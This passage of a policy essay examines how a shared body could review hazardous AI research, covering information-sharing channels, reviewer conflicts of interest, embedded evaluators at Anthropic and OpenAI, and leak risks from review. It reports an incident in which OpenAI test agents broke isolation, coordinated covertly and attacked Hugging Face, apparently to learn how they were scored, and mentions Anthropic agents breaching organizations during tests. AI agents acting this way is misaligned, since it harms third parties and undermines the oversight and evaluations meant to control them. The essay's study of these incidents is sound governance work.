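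This would give independent researchers a clearer way to submit reports than Kolt and colleagues' plan does. But the cheaper training method in case B isn't a flaw, so its inventors would have nothing to report on the form.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by AI companies, announced in March 2025 that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), which the Forum's director gave to Congress that June, lists the six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developers were not members.

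The agreement covers flaws in models (such as jailbreaks), attempts to break into or tamper with models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they learn only for certain purposes, including detecting attacks, designing safety tests and preparing for incidents. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes all of these purposes as serving safety or security. One purpose is to create training data that fixes known safety gaps in a model. The same data might also make the model a better product, and outsiders cannot check how a member used it.

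The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling requests that could be innocent or dangerous. The update doesn't give the number of reports or an example of a warning that changed a company's decision. In May the Forum said the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but again gave no example.

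In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors training models on the outputs of American ones. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Meserole told Congress that copying is a security risk because the copy can gain a model's abilities without its safeguards. US officials have estimated that copying also costs American companies billions of dollars a year in profit, so the members had a strong commercial reason to cooperate, which they might not have for a danger that threatened only the public.

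Some secrecy is necessary, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. The Forum could still follow NASA's example and publish how many reports and alerts it handled each month, sorted by broad subject. It could also publish how often members made changes as a result.

During the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models, Amazon's chief executive took his concern to the White House, even though both companies belonged to the agreement, which covers jailbreaks. Outsiders can't tell whether Amazon also used the Forum. If it did, sharing the finding wasn't enough to settle the matter. Otherwise, members may go elsewhere with problems they consider urgent, perhaps because the Forum can't make a company act.

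The Forum plans to try sharing information with AI companies that aren't members and is exploring how to share it with governments. Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on competition law.

### Legal duties to report incidents

Some reporting is now required by law. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Both duties apply to systems that a company has developed or deployed, and neither law requires researchers to submit a manuscript.

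The Forum wants laws to define reportable incidents narrowly, so that minor events don't draw attention away from serious ones. It would leave near-misses to voluntary channels, and it warns that companies will share less information with one another if doing so triggers a legal duty to report. These concerns are reasonable, although the Forum's members are among the companies that would have to report. Voluntary and compulsory reporting already coexist in aviation, where a pilot who reports voluntarily to NASA must still file any other report the rules require.

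The table applies the AI channels to the three test cases.

| Channel | Case A: gap in DNA screening | Case B: cheaper training | Case C: dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues' plan | No clear route for a group that doesn't develop frontier models | A frontier developer would tell only the government | The government, other participating developers and outside experts would hear |
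| Longpre and colleagues' plan | The centre could help if it accepted flaws in screening software | The method isn't a flaw | Useful mainly if an outside tester found the capability |
| Frontier Model Forum | The university group isn't a member | Probably outside the agreement | A member could warn the other members |
| California and EU incident reports | None required | None required | Probably none unless something goes wrong |

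### The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. Around 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

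The dates of Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's discovery below come from OpenAI's own *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July | The agents began to communicate |
| 11–13 July | They attacked Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out |
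| 29 July | Outside investigators began work at OpenAI |
| About a week later | OpenAI revealed further details at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 26 August | The outside investigators published their report |

Hugging Face knew about the attack but apparently not who was behind it. OpenAI had the agents' records but didn't connect them to the attack until nine days after it began. A channel open to both companies might have shortened that delay, for example if Hugging Face had used it to ask every AI developer to check its recent tests. The Forum's agreement would not have been enough, because Hugging Face wasn't on the list of members Meserole gave in June.

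There may also have been earlier warnings. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that Anthropic's agents had also broken into other companies from supposedly secure test environments. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July and said the tests dated back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). This resembles the six weeks before the 1974 crash, when one airline knew about a danger and the others did not. But the comparison holds only if Anthropic had noticed the breaches before July, since otherwise it had nothing to report.

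### An investigation by invitation

No standing body was responsible for investigating the attack, so OpenAI brought in three researchers. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six in all. After they questioned how OpenAI had selected the data and pointed out gaps, the company invited them back twice and gave them more records.

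OpenAI gave the investigators over a thousand unredacted records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. It limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents during training, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators could describe the general terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. They say that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

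METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records. The need to stay on good terms with the company may have mattered more than the free access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. This openness makes the report more credible, but an investigator with a legal right to the records would not have had to consider whether companies would keep inviting investigators.

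METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Investigators would examine whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour and whether the company's remedies would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts first.

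It isn't clear who would do this work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their own safety standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, but setting standards is a different job from investigating accidents. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the METR report wanted companies to give investigators the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has. That board investigated the 1974 crash and discovered the near-miss at another airline. The team at OpenAI had no comparable way to look for earlier warnings at Anthropic, because OpenAI gave it access only to OpenAI's agents.

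## Staffing a panel and handling conflicts of interest

The people best able to judge a hazardous result often have a stake in the decision. In case B, only someone who has trained large models can check whether the new method cuts costs, and most of these people work for companies that would like to use it. Others compete with the authors for credit or depend on the same funder. A panel that excluded them all would be independent but might not understand the paper. Liang and colleagues saw the same dilemma for their proposed board. The public would not trust it if developers dominated it, but its judgments might become unrealistic if developers were left out.

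In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators examine models and safety practices rather than manuscripts, but they raise the same questions as a hazard review panel about who chooses the reviewers, who pays them and what they may publish.

### Where reviewers could come from

A shared body could recruit from six groups. The table describes general tendencies, which won't apply to every individual.

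| Group | What they know | What they may want | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company researchers | How to train and test the most capable models | An advantage for their employer | Free if employers lend their time, but they can't forget a rival's method |
| Academics | Research methods and the direction of a field | Credit, grants or a job in industry | Modest fees, but few have worked on the largest models |
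| Government evaluators | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and sometimes classified facts about attackers | An advantage for their own country | Public salaries, but foreign authors may not trust them |
| Subject specialists, such as virologists or fraud investigators | How an attacker would use a result and how defenders could respond | Whatever their own field prefers, openness or secrecy | Proper fees, because reviewing AI papers isn't part of their job |
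| Retired or former company staff | How companies work internally | A good price for any shares they still own | Modest fees, but their knowledge dates quickly |
| The body's own employees | Earlier cases and how to run a review | The survival of the body | Full salaries, and no specialist knowledge of most papers |

In 2021 the Partnership on AI listed access to suitable reviewers among the unsolved problems. Human-subjects research has found many reviewers. Jordan counted 11,913 registered review boards in that field in September 2019, each with at least five members, which makes at least 59,000 seats. But institutions fill those seats because their researchers need the boards' approval. Researchers would not need approval from a voluntary panel, so institutions would not have the same reason to staff one.

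Case A is fairly easy to staff. The panel needs a biosecurity academic, an AI researcher and someone who knows DNA screening, though a specialist from one synthesis company might learn about gaps in a competitor's screen. Case C needs people who defend networks and people who test models, and none of them has to work for a rival developer. Case B is the hardest, because most people with the necessary experience work for competing companies.

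### Gaining a research lead

A reviewer with a conflict of interest usually steps aside, or recuses. In a mild form of recusal, which Bak-Coleman (2026) explains in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology let a panelist with ties to a competing drug company join a discussion but not vote on the recommendations the conflict affects. This keeps the conflict from affecting the vote, but in case B a rival's researcher would still learn the method. To prevent that, the reviewer would have to recuse before opening the manuscript, based on a one-line description.

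Cooling-off periods extend the rule to past or future jobs. The journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with AEF-1, a 19-page standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members assess AI systems. The standard's checklist covers evaluators who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but has no specific question about a job they have just left or hope to get. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during a recent assessment of the company, but the checklist answer was still "No". The evaluators seem to have disclosed the talks elsewhere in their report, but the standard didn't require that person to step aside.

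Stricter rules quickly shrink the pool of eligible reviewers. Suppose 60 people could judge the method in case B, 45 of them work for AI companies, and another ten have worked or consulted for one in the past 48 months. A 48-month rule would exclude all 55 and leave five. A ban on joining a competitor afterwards would deter some of those five unless the body paid them for the lost opportunity.

Limiting how many people need to see the method would be easier. If an employee of the body, bound by a cooling-off period, checked the saving, the other reviewers could work from a summary. This puts a lot of trust in one person's technical judgement, and the summary could omit an important detail, such as a need for chips that few people can buy.

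### Delaying a rival

A reviewer might also recommend a delay to give their own company time to catch up. But they might instead favor publication, since a company without the method could copy it as soon as the paper came out. A company that had secretly found the same method would prefer a delay, and its employee couldn't declare that interest without revealing the secret. Knowing where a reviewer works is therefore not enough to predict whether they will favor a delay.

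Random assignment prevents anyone from choosing a friendly or hostile panel, but it works well only if few people in the pool have a conflict. If 10% do, a randomly chosen panel of three will have a conflicted majority about 3% of the time. If 40% do, this happens 35% of the time, and 78% of panels will have at least one conflicted member. The body should remove people with known conflicts first and then draw at random from the rest.

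Mixed panels help if the members have different kinds of employers. Three reviewers from three rival companies could all benefit from holding back a fourth company. Limiting each three-person panel to one company researcher would be safer. Even then, if the other two reviewers each err independently 10% of the time, they will disagree in 18% of cases, and the company researcher will have the deciding vote.

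Ownership can create the same conflict less visibly. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, is one of OpenAI's new outside assessors, and Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that if Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the assessment because of it. No public evidence shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

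### Protecting a funder

When a sponsor also organizes the review, the losing side may suspect the sponsor of arranging the result, as Michael Osterholm did after the second influenza vote. Permanent staff on fixed salaries would have less reason to please the sponsor of any one project, though they could still have reason to please whoever funds their salaries.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund and that the Frontier Model Forum bring together the first contributors. No single company could then punish an assessor by withholding a fee. Assessors might still hesitate to recommend something that all the contributors disliked, such as delaying a whole class of models. Contributions fixed for several years would help, as would an endowment like the one Microsoft gave to the custodian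 of its protein data.

Charitable donations avoid direct payment but raise questions about the donors. METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A shared body could require its large donors to declare such stakes, though some might then donate elsewhere.

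Evaluators also depend on companies for access, and the Hugging Face investigators acknowledged this pressure. Contracts for several reviews would reduce it if the company couldn't cancel later reviews because it disliked the first.

### Favouring a school of thought

Financially independent reviewers can still make the same mistakes if they share the same assumptions. Recusal doesn't solve this, since few people would regard their own view of AI risk as a conflict of interest. Bak-Coleman notes that nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references concern AI, that about a third are self-citations, and that it apparently doesn't use the large literature on conflicts of interest in medicine. This suggests that a fairly small circle wrote AEF-1, though it is weak evidence about anyone's judgement.

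A mixed panel could include people who disagree about how dangerous AI is, as well as people from different professions. But someone has to decide which disagreements the panel should represent. If the existing members choose, they may pick the critics they find most agreeable.

Publishing votes would let outsiders look for patterns across many decisions, such as a reviewer who always favours release. Publishing the reasons as well, as the US biosecurity board did, would show what the members disagreed about. But named votes expose reviewers to pressure from employers, and the reasons may reveal some of the hazardous information. The body could publish each reviewer's votes under a permanent number and add the names after a few years. If the pool of specialists is small, though, people in the field might guess the names immediately.

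### How many hours the work would take

Suppose a shared body receives 1,000 submissions a year and passes 10% of them to full review, where three reviewers spend eight hours each:

1,000 × 0.10 × 3 × 8 = 2,400 hours.

The 100 full reviews would take 2,400 hours. Triage (the first sorting of submissions) adds 500 hours if it takes half an hour per paper, and appeals add another 240 if ten authors appeal and each gets three new reviewers. The total of 3,140 hours is about two full-time jobs. These rates are illustrative, but they suggest that finding reviewers would be harder than paying them. The full reviews involve 300 assignments, so if each reviewer took five, the limit for NeurIPS's ethics volunteers, the body would need 60 people with the right knowledge and no conflict of interest.

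Reviewing a company's model or internal records takes much longer than reading a paper. METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 1,100 hours at 40 hours a week, and two such assessments would take nearly as long as full reviews of 100 manuscripts. Case C would probably be more like this, because there is a model to test and perhaps no paper to read.

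AI could also increase the number of manuscripts. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. With three reviewers spending four hours on each, the work would take

722 × 3 × 4 = 8,664 hours,

or more than five full-time jobs. At five papers per reviewer, it would also take over 430 mathematicians. Four hours is another illustrative figure, and checking a difficult proof properly can take far longer.

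There is no particular reason to think these manuscripts are dangerous, and a hazard review wouldn't have to verify every proof. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. But confirming a theorem doesn't show whether it would help break an encryption system. A body that planned for 100 full reviews a year could receive 700 manuscripts from one company in a day. It could ask companies to sort large batches before submitting them, but the companies would then choose which of their own papers an outsider read.

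### Letting AI do the sorting

A body facing that volume might use AI for triage. If 20 of its 1,000 submissions were dangerous, and the AI system caught 90% of these while wrongly flagging 8% of the harmless ones, it would send 96 papers to full review and miss two dangerous ones. If catching 99% meant wrongly flagging 30% of the harmless papers, 314 papers would need full review, which would take about 7,500 hours. Checking a random 5% of the papers the first system didn't flag would give staff only about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the two dangerous papers it missed.

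The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly worse than human researchers in judgement and reliability. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Agents might do better at triaging papers, which is easier than reconstructing an attack, but overconfidence is especially dangerous in triage because nobody reads most of the papers that the system rejects.

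AI triage also brings back conflicts of interest, because the system might come from a company whose rivals wrote the papers. METR used free access to Anthropic's models for much of the data analysis in its assessment of Anthropic. A review body could avoid some of these conflicts by running an open model on its own computers, but authors could then download the same model and reword their papers until they passed.

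At 1,000 submissions a year, people can do the sorting in 500 hours, and an AI system could serve as a second reader that adds papers to the list for full review but never removes any. At 20,000 submissions, human sorting would take 10,000 hours, so the body would probably have to let the AI system exclude some papers from full review without a person reading them.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

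On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access. Both companies had signed agreements by mid-November, but the terms differ considerably. The table compares Anthropic's agreement with METR to one of OpenAI's four agreements, which is with the non-profit laboratory Transluce. The details come mainly from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

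| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chose METR, which sent six employees | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each person it sends |
| Payment | None from Anthropic | None, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and office space |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legal advice and model architecture | A handful of models and selected internal tests for six weeks, with anything more at OpenAI's discretion |
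| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Transluce controls the report, but can't publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI can request redactions |
| Disputes | METR can publicly question a redaction | Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic withholds the model architecture from them partly because they may also work for other companies. The same worry about a research lead arises in case B.

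Other evaluators at Anthropic are less independent. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs the company's approval to publish its current review. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards, and that prospect could discourage harsh criticism in the meantime. Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture directly for evaluation work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

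On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter with minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence. They wrote that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that the evaluator's payment should not depend on its findings. A fixed fee would satisfy the last condition, but even then a billion-dollar partnership gives Accenture a strong reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

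OpenAI's other assessors are METR, Goodfire and Apollo Research, which looks for AI models that work covertly against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at the company. OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily deter someone who wanted to report a problem.

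Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Mowshowitz argues that the programme as a whole falls short of Altman's pledge but is still worth having. OpenAI replied to critics that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of an NPR story. Its published protocols, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

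Even when a developer can't veto a report's conclusions, it may still keep the evidence for them out of the report. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in its separate study of research speed at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement, which makes its independence more important.

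Both companies choose their own evaluators. A shared body could change that without legal power by keeping a list of qualified people, removing those with conflicts of interest, and drawing a team at random from the rest. A company could object to a particular person for a stated reason, but couldn't pick the replacement.

Companies can share an evaluator whose staff can't share what they learn. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but its team inside Anthropic can't discuss that work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. If both companies' models developed the capability in case C, METR might have staff at each company who couldn't compare findings. The companies would have to agree on at least one person who could see both sets of findings, and on how long that person must wait before working for either of them.

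## Leaks from a review body

Each reviewer who joins a panel is one more person who could leak what the papers contain. A shared body also keeps sensitive papers from many organizations in one place, so a thief could steal the papers of ten laboratories by breaking into one office. The dangerous papers would also be easier to find there, because the body has already separated them from the harmless ones.

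Hazardous research can get out in four ways:

- A reader deliberately passes it on. The reader might want money or disagree with the secrecy, like the colleague who gave away Ralph Merkle's encryption paper in 1989.
- An outsider steals it, either by breaking into the body's computers or by becoming a reviewer under a false name.
- A reader is careless, for example by opening it on a shared computer or pasting it into a chatbot.
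- A reader keeps all the rules but later uses what they remember in their own work.

A leak from a review body is hardest to detect when a reviewer uses a method they reviewed, particularly if they do so years later without remembering where it came from.

### How many readers are too many

Suppose n people read a manuscript and each has an independent probability p of leaking it. The probability that at least one of them does so is

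1 − (1 − p)^n.

If eight people read a file and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 7.7%. The count should include everyone who can open the file, including the staff who run the computers.

More reviewers also make fewer mistakes if they vote, so adding readers has both a benefit and a cost. A dangerous paper gets out if the panel wrongly clears it, or if the panel rightly withholds it and somebody leaks it. If e is the probability that the majority is wrong, the total risk is

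e + (1 − e) × [1 − (1 − p)^n].

The table assumes that each reviewer errs independently 10% of the time and that nobody else has access to the paper.

| Reviewers | Panel wrongly clears a dangerous paper | Paper gets out if each reader has a 1% chance of leaking it | Paper gets out if each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.7% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.7% | 1.4% |
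| 7 | 0.3% | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 8.7% | 1.0% |

Adding two more reviewers to a panel is not worthwhile if they increase the risk of a leak more than they reduce the risk of error. If each reviewer has a 1% chance of leaking, the panel reaches that limit at about five reviewers. A panel of five is no safer than a panel of three, though it would wrongly withhold fewer harmless papers, and a panel of seven is less safe. If each reviewer's chance of leaking is only 0.1%, a panel of seven is reasonable.

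The case for a smaller panel is stronger when reviewers make the same mistakes. If half of each reviewer's error comes from evidence that misleads everyone, going from three reviewers to five cuts the panel's error only from 5.8% to 5.1%, while the risk of a leak rises by almost two percentage points.

A 1% chance that any one reader leaks a given paper would be far too high for a busy review body. If three people read each of 100 papers a year, the chance of at least one leak during the year would be 95%. Even at 0.1% per reader, it would be 26%. Many of the papers would be harmless, but authors might stop submitting their work after the first leak.

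Nobody knows the value of p for reviewers of AI research. The formula also leaves out the risk of a break-in at the review body, which could expose every stored paper at once, no matter how few people had read each one.

### Microsoft's early warnings, 2012 and 2025

The Microsoft Active Protections Program gives security companies advance details of flaws in Microsoft's software so they can protect their customers sooner. It resembles a clearinghouse that passes sensitive findings to defenders. In 2012, Microsoft found that a member had broken its confidentiality agreement, and in 2025 it investigated a suspected leak.

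On 13 March 2012 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature. Two days later it learned that someone had published code that could crash unpatched computers. In *Proof of concept code available for MS12-020* (2012), Microsoft acknowledged that details in the code appeared to match information it had given its partners. Luigi Auriemma, who discovered the flaw, had reported it through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the published code contained a data packet that Auriemma had written for that report. This showed where the code originated but not who leaked it, since several parties had received the packet.

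In May Microsoft announced that one partner, the Chinese company Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had broken its non-disclosure agreement. Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) reported that it had removed the company from the programme and tightened its controls. But Microsoft would not explain how it had traced the leak or exactly what DPTech had done, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak*. The public therefore can't tell whether anyone at DPTech leaked the details on purpose.

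The 2025 case concerns SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organization. Microsoft notified its partners about a flaw on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and attacks began on 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* (2025). Microsoft released a patch the next day, but the attackers could get around it. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative concluded that "a leak happened here somewhere", according to Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers*. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft was investigating whether its programme was responsible.

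No public evidence proves that there was a leak. The timing is suspicious, but a researcher had demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest in May, so other people may have known that a flaw existed.

Microsoft nevertheless changed the programme that July. It restricted the advance notice it gives companies in countries that require them to report flaws to their governments, which would include China, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* explains that these companies now get a general written description at the same time as the patch, instead of working attack code. This makes a leak less useful, but the companies' customers may get protection later.

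An international review body for AI would face the same problem. A reviewer can sign a confidentiality agreement in good faith and still have to break it if their country's law requires disclosure. The body would need to ask about such laws before sending anyone a manuscript.

### Spectre and Meltdown, 2018

A secret can also get out without anyone leaking it. Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in the processors of most computers, could let a malicious program read passwords and other private data. Google and several other groups discovered them independently. Processor manufacturers and other affected companies first learned of the flaws in June 2017 and agreed to keep them secret until 9 January 2018 while they prepared fixes.

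But developers of the Linux operating system work in public, and outsiders noticed that they were making an unusual change in a hurry. Willison's *How the industry-breaking Spectre bug stayed secret for seven months* quotes an observer who thought it looked like a security patch with a deadline. On 26 December an engineer at the chip company AMD explained on a public mailing list why AMD's processors didn't need the change. His explanation mentioned the kind of memory access that caused the problem.

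Google's *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018) announced the flaws on 3 January, six days before the agreed date, because of public reports and growing speculation. Apparently nobody had deliberately broken the agreement. According to an interview in All About Circuits, some engineers were still testing their patches because they had expected the announcement on the 9th.

The companies kept Meltdown and Spectre secret for almost seven months, which was impressive given how many of them knew. But they also left out people who needed to prepare. The news surprised firms including the cloud provider Digital Ocean, SecurityWeek reported. None of the seven companies that answered questions from Congress had told the US government's computer emergency team or the CERT Coordination Center beforehand, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*.

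### What a refusal gives away

A review body could give outsiders similar clues. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 papers it receives are dangerous, and it advises withholding 90% of those along with 2% of the harmless ones. The list of withheld papers would have about 38 entries, including 18 dangerous papers. A paper picked at random from all 1,000 would have a 2% chance of being dangerous, but one picked from the list would have a nearly 50% chance. An outsider would need only the titles and authors' names to work out which laboratories were worth breaking into.

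Even a single refusal can reveal information. If the team in case B cancelled a talk on efficient training shortly after consulting the body, its rivals might guess that the team had found something important. The body could make such guesses harder by declining to confirm which papers it had received. It could also announce all its decisions to authors on the same day each month, though harmless papers would then have to wait as long as dangerous ones.

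This kind of secrecy rules out a detailed public log like Navaie's. An attacker would learn much less from annual totals, but nobody could use them to object to a particular decision.

An attacker could also submit sketches of several harmful methods and learn which was the most promising by seeing which one worried the reviewers. Checking authors' identities would help prevent this. The body could also give shorter explanations, but honest authors would then find its advice harder to understand or dispute.

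### Stolen names and stolen papers

Many AI conferences manage their reviews through a website called OpenReview. On the morning of 27 November 2025, the organizers of one of them, ICLR, learned of a flaw in the site that revealed the names of anonymous authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but somebody had already collected the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers and was circulating them. The next day the organizers found that someone had posted comments on 600 papers naming their reviewers.

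ICLR (2025) found that outsiders had harassed reviewers and offered them bribes, and it learned of possible collusion between authors and reviewers. It froze the discussions, gave every paper to a new area chair and restored the reviews to an earlier version. The organizers had unconfirmed reports that people might have known about the flaw since 11 November. The leak also affected other conferences, according to NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* (2025).

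ICLR publishes its submissions anyway, so the main damage came from the exposed names. An attacker who obtained a hazard review body's list of reviewers would know who had read dangerous work and might be open to threats or bribery. The body could keep reviewers' names separate from the papers, but that would make it harder for outsiders to check for conflicts of interest.

On 16 January 2026 an attacker also downloaded about 500 unpublished submissions to CCS, a computer-security conference, from the review site HotCRP. *Security notice 202601* (Kohler, 2026) explains that a flaw let any author download other authors' papers, although it didn't reveal who had written or reviewed them. An attacker couldn't choose a particular paper, but this limit matters little when they can take hundreds. Some submissions to a security conference could describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet.

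### Safeguards and what they cost

After Meltdown and Spectre, Linux developers wrote formal rules for handling secret hardware flaws. Slides from Kernel Recipes (2019), a developer conference, include complaints that lawyers controlled the process and that bringing in experts was painful. Ordinary non-disclosure agreements didn't work because the developers are not a formal organization that can sign them.

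The Linux kernel documentation page *Embargoed hardware issues* describes how kernel developers keep hardware flaws secret before disclosure. Each flaw gets its own encrypted mailing list, and the response team checks the identity of everyone who joins. Members can't discuss the flaw elsewhere or work on it using shared systems, such as an employer's. Anyone who breaks the rules is excluded from work on that flaw and all future ones. The developers consider this a highly effective deterrent, though it would probably have less effect on a reviewer who stood to make a lot of money from a leak. The technicians who run the mailing lists could still read the messages.

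An AI review body could easily adopt separate lists for each reviewer, so that a thief who got into one reviewer's account would find only the few papers that person was reviewing. The remaining safeguards are more expensive or protect some kinds of research much better than others.

Splitting a manuscript means that no reviewer sees all of it. In case A, a biologist could examine the dangerous sequences while an AI researcher studied the method that produced them. But each part would get fewer opinions. If three reviewers each read a different third and err 10% of the time, there is a 27% chance that at least one part is misjudged. The reviewers might also miss a danger that appears only when the parts are combined. Splitting helps little in case B if the whole method fits in one paragraph.

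If reviewers read abstracts first, most papers would not need a full review, so fewer people would see them. This works well when the hazard is in the details, as in case A. But an abstract claiming a 90% cut in training costs already reveals an important part of case B, and authors who want to avoid scrutiny can write a bland abstract. Staff could also ask for a short description of the possible hazards, but they would have to store it as carefully as the paper.

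In a secure reading room, reviewers would read the paper on a computer with no internet connection and leave their phones outside. This prevents most careless copying, but volunteers on other continents would have to travel a long way. Linux developers found in-person meetings almost impossible to arrange and chose encrypted email instead. Reviewers in the room also couldn't look up references or run large experiments, so they might judge the paper less accurately. In case C, having reviewers visit the company would usually be safer than sending them a copy of the model.

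The body could also give each reader a slightly different copy, so that a leaked passage would identify its source. Two possible wordings at each of three places in the text would distinguish eight readers (2^3 = 8). Auriemma's packet worked a little like this by accident, but every recipient of his report got the same packet. Marked copies mainly deter people who would leak the document itself, since a reader can still describe the idea in new words. Two readers who compare their copies can also find the differences, and if a thief leaked a stolen copy, the marks could point to an innocent reviewer.

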